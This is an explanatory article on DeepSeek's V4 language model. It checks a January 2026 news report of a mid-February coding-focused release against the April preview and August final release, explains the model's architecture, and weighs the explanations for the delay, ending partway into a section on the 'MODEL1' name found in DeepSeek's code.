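# DeepSeek V4: the January 2026 report of a February coding model, and the model that was released

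## DeepSeek and how its models work

On 9 January 2026 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek would release an AI model called V4. It said the model had beaten Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series at coding in DeepSeek's internal tests. The planned date was mid-February, according to CGTN's *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026). On 24 April DeepSeek (2026) released V4 as a preview, in a larger and a smaller version, with a technical report that readers can use to check the January claims.

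Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded in 2015. By 2021, he was buying Nvidia chips in bulk for the AI project that became DeepSeek. Venture capital firms were reluctant to invest at first, and the company did not close its Series A round until May 2026, after the V4 preview was released.

### Tokens, parameters and open weights

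DeepSeek's main products are large language models, programs that continue a text. They read and write in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. DeepSeek's V3 model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Very roughly, 1,000 tokens are 750 words of English, and 100,000 tokens are the length of a novel.

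A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and V3 has 671 billion of them. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including both the user's prompt and what the model has written so far. For coding, it limits how much of a software project the model can work with at a time. Developers usually lengthen the window late in training, because training on long texts takes a lot of computation. DeepSeek first trained V3 on stretches of 4,000 tokens, then raised the window to 32,000 and then 128,000 in two short extra phases of 1,000 steps each.

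DeepSeek publishes its models as open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines, but it keeps the training data private. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) put the download for that model at 690 GB, or about one byte per parameter. That is far too big for a laptop, but DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that a server with a consumer graphics card, costing around $10,000, can run the complete V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second.

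### The models from V3 to V3.2

V3 came out on 26 December 2024. In *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, Willison reported finding the weights online before DeepSeek announced the model. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2024) said that it had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and that the model generated text three times as fast as its predecessor, V2. V3 was also nearly three times as large as V2. It drew attention because its training took so little computing. The technical report gives 180,000 hours of Nvidia H800 chip time per trillion tokens, or about 2.7 million hours for the main training run. That is about 54 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used.

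R1, released on 20 January 2025, made DeepSeek famous outside China. It is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out long intermediate working before it answers and can try an approach, find a mistake and go back. DeepSeek built it on V3's base model using reinforcement learning, a kind of training that scores the model's answers and uses the scores to determine which become more likely. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer becomes more or less likely depending on whether its score is above or below the group's average. DeepSeek (2025) reported results on a par with those of OpenAI's o1, then the best-known reasoning model, and released the code and weights under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

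For the next seven months DeepSeek had V3 for direct answers and R1 for reasoning. V3.1, released on 21 August 2025, merged the two into one model with a thinking and a non-thinking mode. DeepSeek trained V3's base on another 840 billion tokens to improve its handling of long texts. It presented V3.1 as a first step towards agents, which are models that use tools such as a search engine or a command line over many steps.

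The next release, V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025, introduced an architectural change called DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which the model reads only a selected part of the earlier text for each new token. DeepSeek said the model performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus, the last revision of V3.1, and the company cut its prices by more than half the same day. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Debuts ‘Sparse Attention’ Next-Generation AI Model* (2025) quotes the company calling V3.2-Exp "an intermediate step toward our next-generation architecture", so DeepSeek was publicly pointing to a successor more than three months before the January report.

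DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025. It had the same architecture as V3.2-Exp but differed in the training that followed the main run. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), puts the computing budget for this later stage at more than 10% of the main run's, and describes over 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 prompts that the model used to practise working as an agent. DeepSeek (2025) said V3.2 was also its first model that could reason while using tools.

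All five models are built on the base model that DeepSeek trained in 2024. DeepSeek made V3.1 by training V3 further, and V3.2 by training V3.1 further. Sparse attention was the only architectural change between V3.1-Terminus and V3.2. The name V4 therefore implied a new base model trained from scratch, which the year's other releases had not included.

### Mixture of experts

V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, which lets it use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

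A language model is a stack of layers, and V3 has 61. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In an ordinary "dense" model, the feed-forward part is one large network that processes every token. In V3, all but the first three layers replace that network with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert is shared and processes every token. A small trained component called the router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the current token and sends the token to the eight best matches. Each of these layers has its own experts and router.

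Nearly all of V3's parameters are in these experts. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters, and the 257 experts in each of 58 layers total about 656 billion. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry, and any specialisation emerges in training. DeepSeek found some specialisation when it fed different kinds of text to a test model of 16 billion parameters and recorded which experts the tokens went to.

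This design saves computation but not memory. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's LLaMA 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Even Alibaba's dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, about a ninth of V3's size, needs more, at 394 billion. But the next token may need any of the experts, so a server has to keep all 671 billion parameters available. This is why the download is so large for a model that does only as much arithmetic as a much smaller one. V4 uses the same design on a larger scale, with minor adjustments.

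### Attention and the KV cache

Attention is the operation a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. For example, if a program uses a variable defined 500 lines earlier, the model has to draw on that definition to continue the code correctly.

It does this with three lists of numbers, or vectors, which each layer computes for every token. The query represents what the current token needs from the rest of the text. The key represents what a token offers for matching, and the value holds the information it passes on if the match is good. The layer first multiplies the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, and with its own, which gives one score per token. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Last, it adds up the values in proportion to those weights. In the usual notation, with *q* for the query, *K* and *V* for all the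 keys and values so far, and *d* for the length of a key:

$$o = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{\mathsf{T}}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Softmax turns scores into weights, and dividing by the square root of *d* keeps the scores in a manageable range. Each layer of V3 performs this operation in 128 parallel attention heads, so that different heads can pick up different relations in the text.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they do not change as the text grows. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in the KV cache. When a user sends a prompt, the model computes the keys and values for all the prompt's tokens together and fills the cache. Each later step computes a query, key and value for one new token, adds the key and value to the cache, and reads the entire cache to compute attention. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh,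 2026) sums this up as "write-once per token and read-forever".

Every token adds an entry of the same size, so the cache grows in proportion to the text. Storing full keys and values for V3's 128 heads would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek instead trains the model to compress them into a single vector that the heads share. It calls this method multi-head latent attention and had already used it in V2. With a small addition that encodes the token's position, the compressed entry has 576 numbers per layer. At two bytes per number, one token takes up 70,272 bytes across the model's 61 layers. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 70 MB of cache, and one of 100,000 tokens needs about 7 GB. In LLaMA 3.1 405B, which uses a milder form of sharing between heads, the longer text would need about 52 GB, well over half the memory of an 80 GB Nvidia H100 chip.

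As a text gets longer, the work of attention grows faster than the KV cache. The model compares the first token only with itself, the second with two tokens, and the thousandth with a thousand. For a text of *n* tokens, each head makes 1 + 2 + … + *n* comparisons between a query and a key, which comes to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, or about half the square of *n*. The KV cache saves the model from recomputing old keys and values, but the model must still compare each new query with every key so far.

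| | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache in V3 | 70 MB | 7 GB | 100 times |
| Attention work for the last token in V3 | 4 billion operations | 400 billion operations | 100 times |
| Comparisons over the whole text, per head | 500,500 | 5,000,050,000 | about 10,000 times |

The middle row is an estimate from a formula in Singh's paper, applied to V3's dimensions with full attention. The real number is higher because of the compressed format. Passing one token through V3's 37 billion active parameters takes about 74 billion operations, whatever the length of the text. At 1,000 tokens, attention adds roughly 5% to that, which is rarely worth optimising. At 100,000 tokens, attention takes more than five times as many operations as the rest of the model. On these figures, the two are equal at around 18,500 tokens, less than a sixth of V3's context window.

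Memory speed is often a tighter limit than arithmetic, because the chip spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory while a model writes. An H100 can read 3.35 TB per second, so reading 7 GB of cache takes about two milliseconds, and the chip must repeat this for every token. Companies usually reduce the reading needed per user by serving many users at once, since one read of the parameters serves all of them. But each user's text has its own cache, which the chip must read separately. Both the cache's size and the amount the chip must read grow with the context, as *KVSeal* (2026), a paper on compressing stored caches, also points out.

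None of this mattered much when a typical exchange was a few hundred words long. Reasoning models changed that because their working counts towards the context, and Singh describes requests growing from about a thousand tokens towards 100,000 or a million. Coding agents add source files, error messages and the output of every command they run. The V4 technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), opens with this problem and calls the quadratic complexity of ordinary attention a fundamental constraint on reasoning models. Latent attention makes each cache entry smaller, but doubling the length of a text still doubles the cache, and the model still has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. Sparse attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V3.2-Exp, reduces the number of earlier tokens whose values the model reads.

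## The report of 9 January 2026

The Information published its article at 5:11 a.m. US Pacific time under the headline "DeepSeek To Release Next Flagship AI Model With Strong Coding Ability". It marked the story as an exclusive and credited it to "The Information Staff". Non-subscribers could read only two paragraphs, so most people learned the rest from other outlets.

DeepSeek had hinted at a successor to V3 in September. In December, The Information reported, citing six people, that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The January report added a release date and the first test results.

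### What the two sources said

The article relied on two people, whom The Information described only as having "direct knowledge of the plan". They said V4 would come out "in the coming weeks". DigitalToday, a South Korean technology site that retold the article closely, adds that DeepSeek was aiming for the Lunar New Year in mid-February, but that the schedule could change.

The two people also said that DeepSeek employees had tested V4 on the company's internal benchmarks. These initial tests "showed that it outperformed existing models", such as Claude and the GPT series, in coding. The Information did not say which versions of Claude and GPT the employees had used, what the tasks were or what any model had scored.

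DigitalToday wrote that V4 had also made "significant progress" with very long coding prompts. But nobody gave a figure in tokens or explained whether V4 could accept longer prompts than before or just handled long ones better.

The vaguest claim was that V4 had become better at picking up patterns in data at every stage of training, with no loss of performance. This could mean that training ran smoothly throughout, or that the later phases did not damage what the model had learned earlier. In *China & new AI model*, a post on a German marketing blog, Wolfenstein (2026) took it as a claim about training efficiency. Wolfenstein also wrote that V4's answers were clearer and more logically consistent, again without measurements.

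Some of the article was The Information's own commentary, such as the point that better handling of long prompts could help developers on complex projects, which needed no inside source. The article also noted that V3.2, an older model that anyone could already download, had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on some benchmarks. The headline went a little beyond the sources by stating the release and the coding ability as facts, without "plans to" or "sources say".

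### How the claim changed in other outlets

Reuters published a two-sentence version the same day, *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February* (Sharma, 2026). It repeated only the claims of a February launch and strong coding ability, and added that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The full headline attributed the claims by ending with "The Information reports".

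On 10 January, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN ran a longer Reuters version, which included the tests and the long prompts but left out the warning about the date. Reuters still could not verify the report, and DeepSeek had not immediately responded to its request for comment. This version said the tests "suggested V4 could outperform" Claude and GPT, whereas the two people had said that V4 did outperform them in tests DeepSeek had already run.

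Reuters had seen no results, so its caution is understandable. But its softer wording is harder to prove wrong than a claim about a particular test, because almost any strong model "could" outperform its rivals at coding.

Other outlets then stated the claim with more certainty. The Pakistani news channel Dunya News ran Reuters' *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February* without the last three words of the original headline, and added a summary in which DeepSeek "is set to launch" V4. Techzine's *DeepSeek to release V4 AI model with powerful coding capabilities in February* opened by saying that DeepSeek "will release" the model in mid-February, with no source for the date and no warning that it might change. Techzine also wrote that V4's handling of long prompts built on the sparse attention in V3.2-Exp. This was a sensible guess, but Techzine put it right after The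 Information's claims without marking it as its own.

Digital Pakistan's *DeepSeek V4 model coming February with coding focus* began by stating as fact that V4 would launch in mid-February and that it outperformed Claude and GPT. The next paragraph went back to "could outperform". Some outlets kept the warning about the date. Lyall wrote in *DeepSeek readies V4 model as Chinese AI challenger targets coding supremacy* that "the timing is not final".

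The Information's sources had said only that the release would be around the Lunar New Year, but some coverage gave a more exact date. On 9 January the blog post *DeepSeek V4: Next-generation AI model targets coding dominance* added "(Feb. 17)", the date of the holiday in 2026, after a mention of the Lunar New Year. A brief by OODA Loop, an American news and analysis site, gave 17 February as the day DeepSeek "could be targeting".

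The headlines on the coding tests changed more than the articles beneath them:

- OODA Loop's *Insiders Say DeepSeek V4 Will Beat Claude and ChatGPT at Coding* turned a past result on DeepSeek's own tests into a prediction about coding in general. It also replaced the GPT models with ChatGPT, the product built on them. The text below was more careful, and pointed out that nobody could check the claim because DeepSeek had published no benchmark results.
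- Korzhumbayev, in *DeepSeek Prepares to Launch V4 Model Aimed at Beating GPT and Claude*, made the result into a purpose. The two people had told The Information how V4 performed, and DeepSeek may or may not have set out to beat those two rivals in particular. This article, too, noted that there were no independent benchmarks yet.
- PaperAgent, in *DeepSeek V4 Unveiled*, promised to explain why V4's coding power "Beats Claude and GPT", in the present tense, about a model that nobody outside the company could try. The post also had DeepSeek itself announcing the New Year release.

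DeepSeek had made no such announcement. Newsquawk's market news item *DeepSeek to release next flagship AI model with strong coding ability* made the same mistake, calling the story "DeepSeek's announcement" and discussing its possible effect on AI shares.

In a less obvious change, two separate claims became one. The two people had said that V4 beat its rivals at coding, and the article had separately reported progress with long prompts. OODA Loop wrote that V4 outperformed Claude and GPT "particularly when handling extremely long code prompts". *DeepSeek’s Next Move*, a Recode China AI newsletter article from after the New Year, said that V4 might outperform them "on long-context coding tasks". Neither The Information's summary of the tests nor Reuters' version supports this combined claim. V4 could have beaten Claude on short problems and improved on long ones, but still trailed Claude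 on the long ones.

Recode China AI also credited the claims to "Reuters and The Information", but Reuters had only repeated The Information's report. By 25 February Reuters had two sources of its own, but it cited them only to report that DeepSeek had given early access to V4 to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, and none to American chipmakers. Dozens of articles about the coding tests still relied on The Information's two sources.

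Later accounts also made the sources sound closer to the model's development. The report cited people with direct knowledge of "the plan", and someone can know when a company wants to release a model without having worked on it. OODA Loop changed this to direct knowledge of "the project". In a column on 12 January, The Information itself called the sources "insiders" and wrote that they say V4 "is great at coding".

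### What two unnamed people can establish

People inside or close to a company can know when it plans to release a product, and The Information evidently trusted these two. But its other exclusives on DeepSeek from those months cite more people: four, five or six. The two may also have heard the same thing from the same colleague, which would make them effectively one source.

According to Recode China AI, earlier reports had put V4's release in the first half of 2025, and Liang had delayed it because he was unhappy with the results. The date in the January report was therefore already a revised one. V4 came out on 24 April, more than two months after the New Year, but that is weak evidence that the two people were wrong, because DeepSeek may well have been aiming for mid-February in January and then changed its mind.

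The test result is harder to use because it depends on details that The Information did not give, including what the test was. A company's private benchmark has an advantage over a public one because its answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. But its tasks may resemble the ones the company trained on, and outsiders cannot inspect or rerun them.

It also matters which Anthropic and OpenAI models were used in the comparison. Each company sells several at once, from small and cheap to large and expensive, and replaces them every few months. Wolfenstein named GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, but The Information had named neither. Beating those two would be impressive, much more so than beating a cheaper or older model.

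Scores also depend on the test settings. A model usually does better at coding if it can reason for longer, run its code or try again after a failure. For example, a model with a 50% chance of solving each task in one attempt has an expected score of 50%. If the same model gets four independent attempts and any success counts, its expected score rises to about 94%. A comparison is only fair if every model gets the same number of attempts, or if the testers at least say how many each one got.

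Nobody reported the size of the lead or the number of tasks either. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

These were also initial tests, run months before the release. DeepSeek had time to keep training V4, and its competitors had time to release better models. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* reported that by April DeepSeek was describing V4-Pro as "marginally short" of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1-Pro. This does not contradict the January claim, which could only compare V4 with the models that existed then.

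### The claims that can be checked

The release of V4 makes it possible to test four of the claims, some more directly than others:

1. **DeepSeek would release V4 around the Lunar New Year.** This needs only a calendar. Whether DeepSeek really had such a plan in January is a separate question, and the release date cannot answer it.
2. **V4 would be strong at coding.** Public benchmarks can show how much it improved on V3.2 and how it compares with other models that have open weights.
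3. **V4 beat Claude and GPT at coding.** The original tests remain private, so the best available check is to compare the released V4 with the versions of Claude and GPT that were available in January. A comparison with the versions of April answers a different question, though it matters more to someone choosing a model.
4. **V4 had made progress with very long coding prompts.** DeepSeek gives V4 a context window of one million tokens, nearly eight times V3's. That settles how much text V4 accepts. How well it uses that text is a matter for tests on long inputs.

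The claim about patterns in training data is too vague to check. DeepSeek's technical report describes how the company kept V4's training stable, but The Information's wording would fit almost any successful training run. The parameter counts and benchmark scores that blogs attributed to V4 over the following weeks do not come from the January report.

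## The release date: February in the report, April in fact

The Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, and V4 came out as a preview 66 days later, on 24 April. DeepSeek released the final version of the larger model on 13 August, nearly six months after the date in the January report.

### The February test

Hong Kong's South China Morning Post gave an early sign that V4 would be late. It reported that DeepSeek would release only a minor upgrade to V3 before Lunar New Year, because its next flagship, with a trillion parameters, needed more time to train. Newsquawk's *DeepSeek is expected to only release a minor upgrade to V3* attributes this to "sources". The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year* cites only one source, and adds that the model's growing size had delayed its training.

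On 10 February the Japanese bank Nomura still expected V4 on the original date, in the middle of the month, according to Longport's *Is the new model from DeepSeek here?* (2026).

The next day, DeepSeek's app prompted some users to update it. The new version's model accepted about a million tokens, up from 128,000. This was nearly an eightfold increase, though several outlets called it nearly tenfold. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Expands Context Tenfold as Zhipu Rolls Out New Model* (2026) noted that the model's knowledge now ran to May 2025 instead of July 2024. The model still could not interpret images.

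An official DeepSeek assistant explained in a group chat for developers that the website and app were testing a new model structure for long texts, according to AAStocks' *DeepSeek Testing New Long-Text Model Structure With Unchanged API Service*. The API, which other companies' programs use to access the model, stayed on V3.2 with its 128,000-token limit. This was a "grey test", Chinese software companies' term for trying a new version on some users before a general release.

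When Longport's writer asked the chatbot what it was, it answered that it was probably the last form of V3, or a final test version before V4. This is very weak evidence, because a chatbot's description of itself can only come from its training data, its instructions or a web search, and this one's knowledge cutoff was eight months before the January report. Baptista, a Reuters reporter, also treated the model as a version of V3 when writing about the V4 release in April.

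The phrase "new structure" suggests the opposite. DeepSeek had lengthened V3's context window with a little extra training and no change of architecture, whereas V4 has a new kind of attention built for long texts. The February model may well have been a test of that attention, perhaps in a smaller model than V4-Pro. Even so, it would be hard to call it an on-time release of V4, because developers could not use it through the API and DeepSeek had not named it.

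A small version of V4 seems to have existed by then. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026) summarises an article from around March, which reported that DeepSeek had shared it in about January with developers of the open-source frameworks that other people use to run its models. The article also described mid-February as the optimistic release date. That gives some support to The Information's two sources, although the writer may have taken the date from The Information.

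### Forecasts for March and April

On 14 February, Reuters' *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that V4 was still due "soon". DeepSeek did not release it during the Spring Festival holiday.

There was very little evidence for the next two dates, late February and early March. The blog Tech Jack Solutions wrote that both had also passed, and that "the community" had expected a release then. It named no one who cited DeepSeek's own plans as the reason for expecting it.

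The forecasts for April were better:

- **14 March.** A headline on the Chinese technology site DoNews, listed on its page *DeepSeekV4*, had V4 and a new model from Tencent coming out together the next month. Its sourcing was a phrase that means roughly "reportedly". DoNews was right about V4's month but also expected V4 to handle more than text, which it does not.
- **3 April.** The Information expected V4 "in the next few weeks", in an article about Huawei's chips by Qianer Liu. It came out exactly three weeks later.
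- **10 April.** The Chinese outlet Chuangzhiji reported that Liang had told staff V4 would launch in late April, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026). GMT8 Press' *Liang Wenfeng internally announced that DeepSeek V4 will be released* (2026) credits the same news to several informed people.

The last forecast was the most precise, and it attributed the date to the person best placed to set it. But it came only two weeks before the release, when the date was easier to predict. By then DeepSeek had quietly added a "Quick Mode" and an "Expert Mode" to its website, and many people guessed correctly that these were for V4.

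### What came out on 24 April

DeepSeek released two models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Willison thought Pro was the largest open-weights model so far, ahead of Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has 1.1 trillion.

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
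| Total parameters | 685 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Context window | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Download | 690 GB | 160 GB | 865 GB |

The 685 billion parameters given for V3.2 include a small module that predicts further tokens. DeepSeek leaves this module out of its usual count of 671 billion.

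Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3.2, but its download is only a quarter larger because DeepSeek stores most of V4's expert parameters in four bits each, instead of the eight used in V3.2. Flash has less than half as many parameters as V3.2, and its download is less than a quarter the size. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash's base model, the version before fine-tuning, still beats V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's internal benchmarks.

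DeepSeek released both models with open weights under the MIT licence, as it had with R1, and made them available in its app and through its API the same day. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a newsletter article on the release, noted that other Chinese companies had recently been moving away from publishing their models.

DeepSeek called all of this a preview, so users could expect changes, but it did not restrict who could use the models or what they could do with them. 24 April is therefore a sensible release date to use when checking the January report. If only the finished product counted, the date would be August.

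### From the preview to the final version

On 29 June DeepSeek announced that the official release of V4 would follow in mid-July. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026), the company promised better performance in mathematics, coding and agent tasks. It also said API prices would double at busy times of day.

Mid-July also passed without an official release. The first official model was the smaller one, V4-Flash-0731, released on July 31. DeepSeek kept the April architecture and redid only the fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model answers and uses tools. The newsletter article *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reported that this alone put Flash ahead of the April preview of Pro on independent tests.

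V4-Pro-0813 appeared in the API late on 12 August, according to China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026). Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, could not find an announcement that day and linked to another company's page for the model. The formal release came on 13 August. NVIDIA (2026) gives the same date for the weights, again under the MIT licence. It lists one addition, a module for speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by guessing several tokens ahead and having the main model check them together.

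DeepSeek (2026) also let users set the reasoning effort in both models to low for simple tasks, high for everyday agent work or max for hard problems. The new prices took effect on 16 August.

DeepSeek missed its mid-July date by about two weeks for Flash and four for Pro, even though it had announced that date only a couple of weeks in advance. This makes it easier to believe that in January the company was aiming for mid-February. A company that misjudged a date two weeks away for a model already released in preview could also misjudge one five weeks away for a model it was still working on.

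### Why V4 was late

DeepSeek gave no reason for the delay when it released V4. Outsiders have suggested unstable training, a shortage of computing power and problems with Huawei's chips as causes. DeepSeek or Huawei has confirmed some of the facts behind each explanation, but the people who link those facts to the delay are either unnamed or drawing their own conclusions.

#### Huawei's chips

Much of the coverage conflates two versions of this explanation. In one, DeepSeek lost time trying to train V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. In the other, it trained V4 mostly on Nvidia chips but needed time to make the finished model run well on Huawei's.

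Training a model is harder than running the finished model, which is called inference. In training, thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and constantly exchange results, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up all the others. Inference uses far fewer chips at a time, and a failure usually affects only a few users.

DeepSeek had trouble training on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. In August, the Financial Times cited two people in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*, an article about R2, the planned successor to R1. They said Huawei had sent engineers to DeepSeek's office to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. On 29 August, The Information cited three people in reporting that DeepSeek had decided to use Huawei chips to train some of its models.

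Zhou Xinyu, a reporter at the Chinese technology site 36Kr, gave the most direct explanation for V4's delay in an account that ChinaTalk translated. Zhou blamed the move of DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia to Ascend and changes in how the company made decisions. Zhou also reported a serious training failure in mid-2025. An unnamed insider said DeepSeek was having to adapt to different chips at the time, and that people at the company disagreed about the direction of training.

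A failure in mid-2025 can explain why V4 did not come out in 2025, but not much of the slip from February to April 2026. By January, when The Information's two sources expected V4 within weeks, the failure was about half a year old, and DeepSeek's plan presumably took it into account. It could explain the later delay only if the problems continued or returned, which Zhou's account does not establish.

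It is also doubtful that DeepSeek did most of V4's training on Ascend. Baptista reported that DeepSeek did not name the chips it had used, while Huawei said only that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training. ChinaTalk concluded that V4 "probably still relied on Nvidia GPUs", though it dropped the "probably" later in the article. That conclusion fits The Information's December report about smuggled Blackwell chips.

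Later reports support this. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cited two people who said Liang had told investors that Huawei might start delivering training chips to DeepSeek in the fourth quarter of 2026. If DeepSeek was still waiting for those chips after V4 came out, it is unlikely to have trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model mainly on Huawei hardware.

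There is much better evidence that DeepSeek and Huawei worked together on inference before the release. The Information reported on 3 April that V4 would run on Huawei's latest chips. Within hours of the preview, Huawei announced that all its Ascend supernodes supported the model. (A supernode is a large group of chips linked so closely that they can work almost as one machine.) In a livestream that the South China Morning Post covered, Huawei engineers described how they had adapted their chips and software to V4. Huawei said that working closely with DeepSeek before the release had improved performance.

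Some of this work is visible in V4. AI developers usually write the lowest-level code for their models in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which ties the code to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek wrote part of V4's code in a language called TileLang instead. A Chinese technology blogger whom ChinaTalk translated argued that this would make it much cheaper to move V4 to other companies' chips. DeepSeek gives a more modest reason in *DeepSeek-V4*, which is that TileLang balances developers' productivity with running speed.

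According to the newsletter article *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, Huawei's early access to V4, which Reuters had reported in February, was for performance testing. A chipmaker needs a model in advance to tune its software for it. The early access suggests that DeepSeek had a version of V4 good enough to share by late February, and that some of the next two months went into adapting it. It does not show that DeepSeek delayed V4 for Huawei, because Huawei could have done its tuning while DeepSeek was still finishing the model.

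The blog Tech Jack Solutions mixed up the two versions. It took Reuters' report about early access as confirmation of the delay, then said the most widely shared explanation was difficulty training on Ascend chips, citing "analysis in the AI community". But Reuters' report was about who could test a model before release, which has little to do with which chips DeepSeek trained it on.

#### Unstable training

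DeepSeek describes problems with V4's training in its technical report. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, should fall slowly during training, but V4's sometimes jumped suddenly. These jumps are called loss spikes. A bad one can undo part of the training, and engineers may have to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continue from there. DeepSeek had reported no such setbacks for V3, whose main training run it completed without going back to an earlier copy.

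The engineers used two methods against the spikes. One of them, anticipatory routing, changes how the model chooses its experts during training. Normally the router and the experts change together at every step. A sudden change in the model can send tokens to different experts, which then learn from different tokens, and this can make the next change even larger. Anticipatory routing chooses the experts for a batch of text in advance, using a slightly older copy of the parameters, while the rest of the model uses the current ones. A sudden change therefore cannot affect the choice of experts straight away, which gives training time to settle.

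The other method is called SwiGLU clamping. SwiGLU is a function inside each expert that, roughly speaking, multiplies two intermediate results. If both are very large, their product can disrupt the layers that follow, so clamping caps both results before they are multiplied. With a cap of 10, for example, two values of 400 would give 100 instead of 160,000, while values of 3 and 5 would still give 15.

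Two other changes in V4 help with stability. One is mHC, its new way of connecting layers. The other is Muon, a different algorithm for adjusting the parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Muon makes training faster and more stable.

The idea that loss spikes delayed V4 is an inference from the technical report, because DeepSeek does not connect the spikes or the remedies to the release date. The inference is reasonable, since spikes could easily have set DeepSeek back by weeks. But they are common in large training runs, and many models with spikes come out on time. The confirmed technical details might make the inference look better supported than it is.

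#### Too little computing power

DeepSeek has publicly acknowledged a shortage of computing power only for running V4. At the April release, it said Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", Baptista reported. It expected Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes were available in large numbers in the second half of the year.

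A shortage of chips for inference is a fairly weak explanation for the delay. A company that cannot serve many users might decide to wait, but DeepSeek released Pro in April without waiting for the supernodes. It limited how much customers could use the model and charged a high price.

A shortage of chips for training is more plausible. According to ChinaTalk's translation of the 36Kr account, DeepSeek put off work on generating images and other media because it lacked computing power and cash. Liang seems to see the problem similarly. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* cites minutes of an investor meeting in which Liang attributed all the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. But neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed those minutes, and according to a report Fortune (2026) carried in July, Bloomberg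 had not verified online posts about a transcript of such a meeting.

V4-Pro's main training run needed about three times as much computation as V3's. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, while V4-Pro has 49 billion and 33 trillion. On the 2,048 chips that trained V3 in 54 days, V4-Pro's run would have taken around 160 days, not counting fine-tuning or V4-Flash. DeepSeek probably had more and faster chips by then, so the real run may have been much shorter, but training a model this large still leaves a lot of room for a schedule to slip.

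This fits the South China Morning Post's report that the next flagship needed more time because it had grown. The newspaper's sourcing was thin, possibly a single unnamed person, but the report correctly predicted a minor upgrade and no new flagship before the New Year holiday. On 11 February, users got a longer context window in the app and nothing called V4. The report is also the only one of these accounts that offered a reason in advance for V4 missing the New Year.

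The release most likely slipped from February to April because V4-Pro was not finished. That would also fit the small version of V4 that framework developers reportedly had in January, since DeepSeek's employees could have been testing a smaller model while the larger one was still training. It is harder to say why Pro took longer than planned, because its size, a lack of chips and the loss spikes would each have delayed it.

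## MODEL1 in DeepSeek's public code

Around 20 January 2026, eleven days after the January report, developers found the name "MODEL1" in an update to *FlashMLA*, DeepSeek's public library of attention code used by V3 and V3.2-Exp. The name appeared next to "V32", the label for V3.2. DeepSeek had never announced a model called MODEL1, and many developers took it for V4.

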